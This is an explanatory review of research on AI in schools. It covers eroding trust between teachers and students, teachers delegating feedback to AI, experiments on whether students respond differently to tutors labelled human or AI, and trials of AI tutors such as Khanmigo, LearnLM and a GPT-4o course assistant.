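Other sources give more support to the Brookings report's account of trust. Teachers judge students' effort and understanding largely from written work, and students judge teachers' attention partly from the comments on that work. AI can now write both the work and the comments, so teachers and students have a reason to doubt each other.

Brookings' *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which more than half of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said in 2024 that AI had made them more doubtful that students' work was authentic. NPR and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers for Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), and nearly six in ten said AI was eroding trust between students and teachers.

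In the Brookings interviews, a much smaller share of teachers, 16%, called the erosion of trust a significant concern. The method may explain part of the difference, because agreeing with a pollster's statement takes less conviction than raising a problem in an interview. The Brookings teachers also came from many countries and were interviewed in 2025, some months before the poll.

Teachers have some reason to suspect students of using AI without permission. In the survey for *Hand in Hand*, 53% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for help with homework when the teacher did not allow it. One mathematics teacher told NPR that AI has not necessarily eroded trust, because students cheated long before it arrived. But teachers could often recognise an essay copied from a classmate or a website. AI writing is harder to identify, because detection software makes mistakes and other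 software rewrites AI text to sound more human.

Teachers have responded by watching students more closely. About four in ten of those in the NPR/Ipsos poll had set more handwritten work because of AI, and about four in ten had moved more assignments into class. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, used to give extra credit to students who sent her a photograph of themselves at a beach clean-up. She stopped after her son showed her how easily AI could fake a picture of the event's registration table. Students who had really cleaned beaches lost the extra credit too, much as honest writers lose out in Zhu and Molnar's model.

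Students resent being suspected of using AI, especially when they have done nothing wrong. Tim Gorichanaz of Drexel University found that some were surprised when instructors they thought trusted them accused them, according to the National Education Policy Center's website. Many expected to work "defensively" from then on, and one suggested recording the screen while writing. Another complained that the instructor trusted detection software "more than she trusts us".

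Suspicion of teachers is newer and less well measured. About half of the students and parents in the 2025 surveys agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* reports that students increasingly question whether their teachers' materials and feedback are the teachers' own work. Students in the study trusted teachers less when the teachers used AI to write lessons and assignments without saying so.

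Students' and teachers' doubts about each other can easily reinforce one another. A student who thinks software will mark her essay has less reason to write it herself, and a teacher who thinks software wrote it has less reason to spend an evening on comments. The surveys and interviews support each effect separately, but they don't follow the same class long enough to show that one leads to the other.

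### Handing over feedback and messages to parents

For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in spring 2025 in a large American school district that had encouraged them to use MagicSchool AI, a tool designed for teachers. A middle-school teacher sometimes removed students' names from their work and pasted it into an AI system to help him grade it. A high-school teacher used AI to start drafting feedback, then edited it and graded the work personally.

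Some students noticed when their teachers used AI. After one science teacher set some AI-written questions about a video, a girl asked whether ChatGPT had written them, because they were "weirdly worded". A substitute teacher said students who saw him using ChatGPT told him he was cheating. Another teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they knew teachers were using AI, because they would think the school wasn't supporting their children properly.

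*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The table shows how many of the teachers would accept each kind of help from AI.

| Task | AI writes a draft or more | AI gives ideas or checks only | No AI | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
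| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Messages to parents | 3, and 1 for some messages | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Teachers gave AI the most work where they could check the result against something fixed, such as a textbook, and did almost all the encouraging themselves. Quiz marking was the exception. AI marking is easy to check against an answer key, but only one of the six government-school teachers accepted it, compared with four of the five in private schools. Several who refused said students expected to see their teacher's effort in the marking.

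This resembles the penalty for AI-written messages between friends, but the one student in the study accepted AI wording if it carried the teacher's own reading of the work, and objected to comments that a teacher had pasted in unread. For this student, discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to go to someone else for help, but would not reduce motivation to learn. The researchers therefore suggest that teachers disclose what they checked and changed, not just that they used AI. One student is too few to tell whether this would work, and the teachers disagreed about disclosure. One always told students about using AI, while another expected students to think that AI feedback wouldn't help them improve.

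Reading students' work also shows a teacher when half the class has misunderstood a chapter, or when a girl who usually writes three pages has handed in four lines. If AI reads the essays and drafts the comments, the teacher may miss this even when the comments are good. In the Punjab study, one teacher used AI to analyse his students' marks but would not let a forecast based on them decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the forecast did not account for the illness.

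### Where the saved time goes

The case for AI in schools is that it does the paperwork and leaves teachers more time for students. Teachers do save time, but estimates of how much differ widely. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 63% put the saving at two hours or less. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Gallup asked about the time saved on each task and added up the answers, which can easily give a higher total than teachers would estimate for the whole week. Gallup's figure also covers only weekly users.

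Some evidence suggests that teachers spend the time AI saves them on students. In the *Hand in Hand* survey, 55% of teachers agreed that AI gives them more time to interact with students directly, and teachers who used AI in more ways were more likely to see such benefits. Teachers told Gallup they spent the saved time on more detailed feedback, individual lessons and emails to parents, and on getting home earlier.

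All of this comes from teachers' own accounts, and people tend to think well of a tool they have chosen. Some of the time also goes to finding out whether work is the student's own, which 71% of teachers in the same survey said was extra work created by students' use of AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* mentions a large English trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation in which teachers kept a weekly diary of their workload. A similar diary could record time spent with students, and the students could report whether they noticed any difference.

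Which tasks AI takes over probably matters more than how many hours it saves. When a teacher uses AI for worksheets, students lose little, and she could use the saved time to talk with them after class. But if AI reads essays or writes to parents, she loses some of her contact with students and families, and would have to spend much of the saved time with them to make up for it.

Many of the teachers Dangol's team interviewed wanted relief more than extra time with students. One said AI helped her most by improving her work-life balance, and another feared burning out. Students may still gain if their teachers are less tired in class or stay in the job for another year.

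## One tutor with two labels: does a student need the tutor to care?

When teachers let AI write feedback or encouragement, they assume that students respond to the words, whoever wrote them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) tested this by keeping the tutor the same and changing only what students believed about the tutor. Their 27 students, all from introductory programming courses, had two tutoring sessions by text chat. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same experienced instructor wrote the messages in both sessions.

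### Half an hour with each tutor

In each session, the student read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what each one did. The tutor followed a script. It gave students who were stuck a vague hint before a specific one, and it sent students who solved a problem alone a message such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" Students also chose how hard the next problem should be. Because an AI would normally reply faster than a person can type, the researchers claimed to have slowed it down to give students time to think.

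After ten students, the tutor worried about unintentionally treating the two sessions differently. From then on, the tutor did not know which label each student had seen.

After each session, students rated how well the tutor met the three needs in self-determination theory and how much they enjoyed the session. The table gives the median, the middle student's score.

| What students rated | Highest possible score | Tutor labelled human | Tutor labelled AI | p-value |
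|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Sense of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Students felt equally competent with both tutors, and 13 of them said in interviews that the feedback felt similar. Relatedness differed most, with the widest gaps on the statements "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me".

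Two of the p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with four tests, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance can be as high as 20%. Vu and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold of 0.0125, and none of the differences met it. With only 27 students, the relatedness gap would have had to be about a fifth larger to meet it, so the study was too small to confirm an effect of the size it found.

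The interviews were consistent with the ratings. Eleven students doubted that an AI could offer real connection or care, and one asked, "can a robot really care about me?" Another objected when the supposed AI typed "haha", saying "I know you're not actually laughing". The same kind of joke or greeting seemed friendly when it came from a human.

Four students said the human tutor motivated them more, but five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, including one who did not want to overwhelm the tutor with questions. Another said of the AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge". For two students, though, the pressure was a reason to try harder or get the answer right.

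The label also changed what some students wrote. Nine were chattier with the tutor labelled human. Seven explained themselves more fully to the one labelled AI because they expected a person to work out what they meant, while three did the opposite and left the AI to organise their thoughts. This could affect learning, because putting a question into words is a way of understanding the problem.

Students may have doubted the human label. Vu's team did not ask whether they believed it, and some thought the tutor labelled human sounded like an AI, partly because of the tutor's enthusiasm and correct punctuation. Such doubts would have made the two sessions feel more alike and hidden some of the label's effect. But the interviewer asked students to explain why their ratings differed, which encourages people to find reasons. Nine students cautioned that the differences might come from the problems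 they had been working on. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews, and Vu's team did not test what the students had learned.

### Working longer for a person

Whether students feel cared for matters more to a school if it changes how they work. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, recruited 150 adults online for a tutorial on drawing pictures with code and analysed results from 148. At four points, participants submitted their code and received comments written by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model.

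The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first waited five seconds for comments labelled as AI, and the second waited a minute for the same kind of comments, also labelled as AI. The third also waited a minute, but for comments that supposedly came from a human teaching assistant.

People who believed the assistant was real spent 28% longer on the task than people who had waited just as long for AI comments (948 seconds against 741, or 0.61 SD). They did not rate the comments as significantly more helpful, and their programs were not significantly longer or more complex. The difference in time (p = 0.013) narrowly missed the 0.01 threshold that the researchers had set in advance to account for testing several outcomes.

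A larger problem is that only 27 of the 50 people in the assistant group believed the story or were unsure about it. Morris and Maes left the 23 sceptics out of their main comparison, as planned, but random assignment makes groups comparable only when everyone stays in them. The published effect sizes imply that the sceptics spent roughly 500 seconds on the task. Including them brings the average for the whole assistant group to about 745 seconds, almost the same as the AI group's 741. So telling people that a human was reading their code did not, on average, make them work longer.

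Belief may still have motivated the 27 believers and disbelief discouraged the 23 sceptics, with the two effects cancelling out. Morris and Maes favour this explanation. The sceptics' programs were 0.77 standard deviations less complex than those of people who knew from the start that the comments came from AI, and the researchers suggest that people put in less effort when they suspect they are being deceived. Believers and sceptics had similar coding experience and opinions of AI before the study.

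It is just as possible that people who were enjoying the tutorial were more inclined to believe the story. The researchers asked about belief only at the end, when participants already knew how the session had gone. Or people who pay little attention to a paid online task might both work less and assume that the feedback is automatic. More of the sceptics skimmed their feedback (26%, against 7% to 10% in the other groups), but that is only six of 23 people.

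In her essay *The Motivation Ceiling*, Morris concludes that AI tutoring without a human can motivate students only up to a limit, which better design will not remove. One session with volunteers on an unfamiliar website can't establish such a limit, especially when the average effect of the human label was close to zero.

The length of the wait for feedback had a clearer effect. Among people who knew that their comments came from AI, those who waited a minute wrote more complex programs than those who waited five seconds (0.55 SD), and this difference passed the stricter threshold. Perhaps the pause gave them time to think. In studies that compare instant AI feedback with slower human feedback, any advantage for human feedback may therefore come partly from the delay.

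### When students learn who wrote the comments

Learning who wrote feedback changes students' opinions of it more reliably than it changes their work. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, had 472 university students evaluate feedback before and after learning whether a human or an AI had written it. Once they knew, they rated the AI's feedback lower and preferred the human's more strongly. The pattern was the same across fields, academic levels and genders. This resembles the effect of labels on single replies in conversation, although these students were judging advice about their own courses.

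Not every study finds a preference for humans. Vu and colleagues cite research by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which participants found an AI feedback provider more trustworthy than a human one, particularly in its expertise. Students may reasonably expect a machine to know grammar better than a teaching assistant does and still doubt that it wishes them well.

In experiments published in 2009, which Vu and colleagues summarise, Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed feedback on their essays, telling some that it came from an instructor and others that it came from a computer. The supposed source had little effect on performance. However, some students who thought a computer had written the feedback discounted its praise because they assumed it was programmed to praise everyone.

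Their objection is about information as much as care. A student learns nothing about her own essay from praise that everyone receives. A modern AI tutor can say which paragraph worked and why, so it could answer this objection without seeming to care about her. One of Vu's students valued the supposed AI's "nice thinking" because it meant the student was on the right track.

Other studies compare feedback that an AI actually wrote with feedback from people. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback performed 0.25 SD better, with a margin of error from 0.11 SD worse to 0.60 SD better. Their opinion of the feedback was 0.20 SD lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that AI and human feedback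 are equally good, and the results varied greatly between studies.

Such studies also can't separate the label from the content. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback*, Er, Akçapınar and colleagues (2025) found that students in a Java programming course improved their work more after feedback from an instructor than after feedback from GPT-4, although they didn't know who had written it. The instructor's comments must therefore have been more useful. A newer model might close that gap, but better comments would not change what students think of the source.

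### How closely relationships and learning are linked

A teacher offers far more over a year than a stranger's comments. The evidence on longer relationships is mostly correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. *The Influence of Affective Teacher–Student Relationships on Students' School Engagement and Achievement* (Roorda, Koomen and colleagues, 2011) combined 99 studies covering 129,423 students from preschool to high school. The studies measured how warm or troubled each student's relationship with a teacher was, and the table gives the results for warm relationships.

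| Studies included | Link with engagement | Link with achievement |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Same person or method measured both | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Different people or methods | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Achievement measured by grades | – | 0.24 |
| Achievement measured by tests | – | 0.07 |
| Outcome measured at least a grade later | 0.20 | 0.16 |

With a correlation of 0.16, a student whose relationship with the teacher is one SD warmer than average would be expected to score 0.16 SD above average, at about the 56th percentile instead of the 50th. For engagement, which includes effort, attention and interest in school, the correlation of 0.39 would put the student at about the 65th percentile.

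The smaller figures in the table are reasons for caution. The link with engagement is much weaker when the two measures come from different sources. When the same student rates both her teacher's kindness and her own effort, a good mood can raise both answers. The link with achievement is more than three times as strong for grades as for test scores. A warm relationship may lead students to do more of the work that counts towards grades, but teachers may also mark students they like more generously.

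The link persists when researchers measure achievement at least a grade later, so a good mood on one day is less likely to explain it. But a student who did well last year may have a warmer relationship with this year's teacher and do well again next year for the same reasons as before.

More recent reviews cover many more students but don't solve this problem. *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 meta-analyses, based on about 2.64 million students. It found large correlations of similar size between teacher-student relationships and eight kinds of outcome, including achievement, motivation and well-being. The correlations were stronger for middle and high school students than for younger ones. Its result for achievement is more favourable than Roorda's, but it is still based on correlations.

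*Detangling the Connection Between Teacher Support and Student Engagement in Math Education*, a conference paper from April 2026, separates emotional support from instructional support in mathematics lessons. Across 36 studies, it reports an average correlation of 0.28 between teachers' support and students' engagement. Emotional support had stronger links than instructional support with how students felt in lessons (0.36) and how they engaged with others (0.42). We would expect a caring teacher to matter most for these parts of engagement, which are less directly related to test scores than effort or understanding.

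In *Meta-Analysis of the Instructional-Relational Model of Student Engagement and Math Achievement*, Zhang, Li and Wang estimate that engagement accounts for about 32% of the link between teachers' support and mathematics achievement. They call for research on which comes first, because all their evidence is correlational.

Experiments that improve relationships and then measure learning would be better evidence. Kincade, Cook and Goerdt (2020), in *Meta-Analysis and Common Practice Elements of Universal Approaches to Improving Student-Teacher Relationships*, analysed how well school programmes improve these relationships, but not how much students then learn.

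### Someone who can be disappointed

Many teachers would say that care has to come from someone who can be proud of a student or disappointed in her. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, a post on its teaching website, defends this view and describes education as a relationship in which teachers and students hold each other to shared standards. On this view, a teacher's confidence encourages students because it comes from a person, whereas no student works to make an automated marking service proud. More convincing text would not help, because students would still know that no one was behind it.

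In Vu's experiment, a human wrote the messages labelled as AI, and students still tended to feel less cared for. If that result holds up in a larger study, improving an AI tutor's wording would not remove the gap as long as students kept their present beliefs about AI.

The same experiment is some evidence against the view that care must be real to have an effect. The tutor gave students the same kind of attention in both sessions, but they seem to have felt it less when they thought it came from an AI. In Morris and Maes's study there was no assistant, yet the people who believed there was one reported the greatest interest and enjoyment. Over a single session, students seem to respond to the care they think they are getting.

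Real care may matter more over a longer period because it leads a teacher to act, for example by asking the boy who struggled with fractions why he stopped putting his hand up. Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, argues that such judgments connect tasks that look separate. What a teacher learns from marking affects her next lesson, and a comment that fits the marking criteria can still be wrong for a student who has lost confidence.

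Han also argues that automation has a lasting limit because nobody can fully predict how people learn. But human teachers can't fully predict it either, so this doesn't show that they will always do better than software. A stronger argument is that teachers can see things a tutoring program usually can't, such as a student's face or who she has stopped sitting with.

Accountability is the hardest part of the argument to test with these studies. The boy did his worksheet partly because his teacher would ask for it on Thursday, whereas the tutors in both experiments were gone after the session, so no one could disappoint them later. Morris and Maes did ask people whether they felt someone would judge their work, and the answers barely differed between groups. In a fairer test, a tutor would set work and ask for it a few days later.

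### A tutor that doesn't judge

Other researchers think an AI tutor can provide much of this support itself. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) want AI tutors to motivate and connect with students as good human tutors do. They cite one study in which pairs of students with better rapport completed more problems, and another in which tutors with stronger rapport got students to explain their reasoning more. They acknowledge that some students may react differently to the same text if it comes from an AI.

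Vu's results suggest that an AI tutor can make students feel capable, even if they don't feel that it likes them. Students' sense of competence did not depend on whether the tutor was labeled as an AI, and some found the supposed AI's praise encouraging. One student who had started with little confidence said that its compliments made success seem possible.

Warm wording may also lose its appeal over time, as it largely did in Kirk's month-long trial. A student who enjoys an AI tutor's enthusiasm in September may skip over it by November.

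The strongest reason to want a tutor that doesn't care is that some students are afraid of looking stupid in front of one who does. They may not ask their questions, and then even an excellent human tutor can't help them. The Western University post concedes that AI may be better for a student who is too embarrassed to raise something with a teacher. Embarrassment may be one reason many students in the *Hand in Hand* survey preferred AI to a teacher when they were stuck.

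But a teacher's judgment also motivates some students. The two students who felt they had to do well for Vu's human tutor would lose that motive with an AI, while the student who worried about asking too many questions could ask them freely. Vu and colleagues therefore see human and AI tutoring as complementary. A school could let students bring their first confused questions to an AI and show a teacher the finished work.

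This division has a drawback for the students who are most afraid of being judged. They would probably use the AI most and get the least practice admitting to a person that they don't understand. Vu's study can't show whether practising with an AI makes that easier, because each student had only one session with each tutor.

### Does simulated care deceive students?

Software that claims to be a human teaching assistant is plainly deceptive. An AI tutor that is open about being an AI but tells a student it is proud of her is a harder case. If she believes it, she has probably been misled, since there is no good evidence that current AI systems feel pride. If she doesn't believe it, she hasn't been deceived, but the words may have little effect on her.

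People can also be moved by something they don't believe, as they are by a film. Several of Vu's students seem to have reacted this way, since they knew or believed that the tutor was an AI and still found its praise encouraging. So an AI can encourage students without deceiving them, although its encouragement may work less well than if they thought a person meant it.

Adults and older students are probably hard to mislead in this way. Vu's students were 18 or 19, Morris and Maes's participants were 37 on average, and many of them were quick to suspect AI even when the researchers said the tutor was human. But a seven-year-old may well believe a tutor that says it missed her over the weekend.

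Much of what a good tutor says, such as "You did that without help," describes the student and would be true whoever wrote it. "I'm proud of you" is true only if the tutor feels proud. An AI tutor could limit its praise to what the student did and tell the teacher when a student has solved something difficult, so that the teacher, who can feel pride, can express it.

A teacher who sends AI-written comments under her own name takes a risk similar to the one taken by the researchers who invented an assistant. Her students know her, so they are more likely to believe she wrote the comments, and they may feel more betrayed if they find out she didn't. Morris and Maes suggest testing a label such as "AI-assisted feedback reviewed by your instructor". This would be honest only if the instructor actually reviewed the feedback, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

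## AI tutors with and without a human beside them

Schools that buy an AI tutor must also decide how much human time to pair with it. One school might have a tutor meet the same three students every day and use software only to plan the sessions. Another might have one adult supervise thirty students working on laptops. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford University programme that studies tutoring, ranks such arrangements by relational intensity, meaning how deep and consistent the human connection between student and tutor is. The table lists the four models and the accelerator's view of the evidence for each.

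| Model | Who works with the student | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring, in person or online | A human tutor, with no AI during sessions | Strong, especially in person |
| Human tutoring with AI support | A human tutor, whom AI helps behind the scenes | Early, but possibly as effective or more so |
| AI tutoring with human support | AI, while a human oversees and steps in | Early; results depend on how schools run it |
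| AI only | AI | Effectiveness unknown |

If AI takes over a tutor's scheduling and notes, the tutor has more time for the student. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a tutor could offer a closer relationship than ordinary in-person tutoring does.

Tutoring models with more human contact have better evidence, but the contact may not be the reason they work. Stanford's definition of high-impact tutoring includes a strong relationship, but also small groups, trained tutors, structured materials and at least 90 minutes of sessions a week. Programmes during the school day have roughly twice the effect of programmes outside it, probably because students don't need to sign up or arrange transport. In Washington, D.C., students were 7% less likely to be absent on days when they had tutoring. They may have come because they wanted to see the tutor,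 or because someone would notice if they didn't.

### Encouragement without instruction

Many students given software to use alone don't use it. The accelerator cites a study of 181,000 students with access to a maths platform, in which 41% never logged on and 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week.

Robinson's team tested whether a person could change this by encouraging pupils without teaching them. In two trials with 355 pupils in total, they randomly assigned children to use an AI reading tutor alone or with a human tutor beside them. One trial ran in after-school programmes, with pupils in grades 1 to 5 (roughly ages 6 to 11) and programme staff as the tutors. The other ran during the school day, with pupils in grades 1 to 3 and middle school students who did well in English as the tutors. More than 80% of the children in both trials came from poor families.

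Each human tutor met two to five pupils at a time. Each session had a 10-minute check-in, 15 minutes on the AI tutor and a few minutes of reflection. The human tutor kept the pupils working and fixed technical problems, while the software did all the reading instruction. Pupils working alone had the full 30 minutes for the software.

| | After school, alone | After school, with a tutor | In school, alone | In school, with a tutor |
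|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used the AI tutor | 61% | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| Minutes of use per week | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Stories read per week | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 2.05 |

Of the pupils working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the AI tutor. Those with a human tutor read 71% more stories after school and 80% more in school, even though they had half as much time. Both differences were statistically significant. But pupils working alone read so little that 71% more meant one extra story about every five weeks. The company behind the platform recommends at least 30 minutes a week, and neither group came close.

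Reading scores did not improve. The estimates were slightly negative in both districts, with wide margins of error, and the children got very little extra practice. Having a human tutor added about 22 minutes of use after school and 98 minutes in school over the whole programme. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Carly Robinson, who led the trials, says, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

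The human tutors did not significantly increase the share of pupils who ever logged on. In the school-day trial, nearly half of the pupils with a tutor never used the AI, perhaps because many sessions did not take place. Robinson doesn't know why so many children stayed off the platform. Some may have found it dull, and some teachers may have given pupils other work, which could have been just as useful.

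Differences between schools were larger than the effect of the human tutor. At one of the two schools in the school-day trial, pupils working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, compared with 3 minutes at the other. This 15-minute gap is more than three times the 4.4 minutes that a human tutor added on average. After school, most of the gain came from one of the five sites, and at another site pupils with a tutor used the software less than those without. Each site had only 12 to 24 pupils with a tutor, so these figures are rough. Still, protected time at school seems to have mattered more than a tutor's encouragement.

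### Two years with Khanmigo

A larger trial in Tennessee got students to log on by putting the software into lessons they already had to attend. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two school years. The participating students were behind in maths and had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in small groups with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. Students in the other grades continued with their usual mix of teacher-led practice and other software.

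Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week. Their maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD more over a school year than those of the other grades, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but the trial was too small to show that the effects in the two years differed.

The gains, roughly 0.007 SD per hour of practice, do not seem to come from the AI. Oreopoulos and Low compare them with an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the platform best. Because this compares different studies, it can't rule out a small contribution from the AI tutor.

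Students rarely talked to Khanmigo, so it is unlikely to have contributed much. The researchers matched message records to practice records for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% wrote to the tutor at least once. But the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

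| Messages to Khanmigo during maths exercises | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to its questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic messages | 9.3% |

Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The short answers are harder to judge, because a tutor that constantly asks questions will naturally get them.

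In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor more prominent by having the chat window open automatically, but students wrote to it no more often. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the key part of personalised teaching. Their trial didn't test this, because students in every grade had an adult in the room. Even so, few students talked to the software.

A rule in the software may supply some of the missing pressure. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school students in the same district to use another maths platform with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so they couldn't skip what they didn't understand. Among students under this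 rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on a question they had practised. The result was only marginally significant, but here the AI was the only difference between the groups.

### Sal Khan's reading

Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, gives a more favourable account of the Tennessee trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He thinks the number that matters is 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain for students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year.

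Oreopoulos and Low estimate the effect of attending at 0.14 SD. They divided the second-year effect on everyone in the chosen grades, 0.084 SD, by the share of time those students spent in the programme, 0.61, rather than comparing the students who stayed. This assumes that the programme helped students only while they attended it. If they kept some of the benefit after leaving, the true effect of attending is smaller than 0.14 SD.

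The researchers had a good reason not to compare the students who stayed. Students leave the programme when they catch up, so if Khan Academy works, the students who remain will be the ones it helped least.

Khan's argument about the comparison group is stronger. In 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades also used practice software, so the trial compares Khan Academy with similar products as well as with teaching without them. But all of these figures cover practice, software and AI together. Khan agrees that students seldom used Khanmigo, and blames its design, which had it respond only when they asked. His organisation has since rebuilt it to be part of the practice from the start.

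Even a gain of 0.06 SD may be good value. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost at about $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, which raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD.

### Where AI tutors taught well

AI tutors can teach students who engage with them. Oreopoulos and Low summarise a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-run active class and another with an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, according to a test immediately afterwards. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students studying material for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

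These results show that students don't always need a bond with an AI tutor to learn from it. But the Harvard students already had a reason to work, because they were taking a demanding course with teachers, classmates and grades, and the AI replaced one lesson of it. A twelve-year-old in Tennessee who is behind in maths may need someone to get her started every day for a year.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The students used Eedi, a maths platform, in class. When a student got a question wrong, the platform either showed a written hint or connected the student to a tutor by chat. In some chats, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the others, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one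 before the student saw it.

| After a wrong answer | Written hint | Human tutor | AI drafts, human approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right at some point before the next topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did at least as well when AI drafted the messages. They did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic, but that advantage is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage.

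Tutors sent 76% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with one or two characters changed. About 44% of their edits changed the pace, often because the model kept asking thoughtful questions after a student had lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a student she had already helped twice, but LearnLM couldn't, because it had no record of earlier sessions.

This is good evidence that AI can write a tutor's messages, but weaker evidence that it can replace the tutor. A human was responsible for every message, and students saw the same screen whoever had drafted the message. The tutor also contacted the student after each mistake, whereas the Tennessee students had to ask for help. Eedi's tutors valued LearnLM mainly because it let them support several students at once. That would make tutoring cheaper but give each student less of the tutor's attention. The SCALE Initiative's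 *Research Notes*, another Stanford publication, also raises the trade-off between cost and personal connection.

AI can also advise a human tutor without writing to the student. In the *Tutor CoPilot* trial (2024), students whose tutors received live suggestions from AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and up to 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating. The researchers estimate that a full year of this tutoring would raise scores on a standard test by only 0.024 SD. AI help for teachers can also do harm. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

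An AI tutor that talks to students directly has also done well in ordinary schools. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2024 trial by Henkel and colleagues in eleven schools in Ghana, where students messaged a maths tutor called Rori through WhatsApp. Students used it in two sessions a week at school, and the researchers found gains of about 0.36 standard deviations. Holding the sessions at school may have helped, because students didn't have to find the time themselves.

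### When access lowered grades

An AI tutor can also make things worse. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) describes a trial that Jing Liu and others at the University of Maryland ran with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor had selected.

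Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. A difference that large would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD. Students who were the first in their families to go to university lost the most.

The assistant also seems to have displaced contact with instructors. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, includes a survey in which students who used the assistant more often reported asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages than classmates who did not use it. But students chose whether to use the assistant, and those who disliked approaching an instructor may have been the most likely to use it.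 About 74% of students' requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

The result on grades is less certain than its size suggests. With only fifteen instructors per group, a few strict markers could have moved the average, and across all the courses the fall was 0.29 SD and not significant at the usual threshold. Participation might also have fallen because instructors with the assistant set fewer online tasks. Students in the other sections could have used ChatGPT, so the trial tests the effect of adding an official assistant more than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

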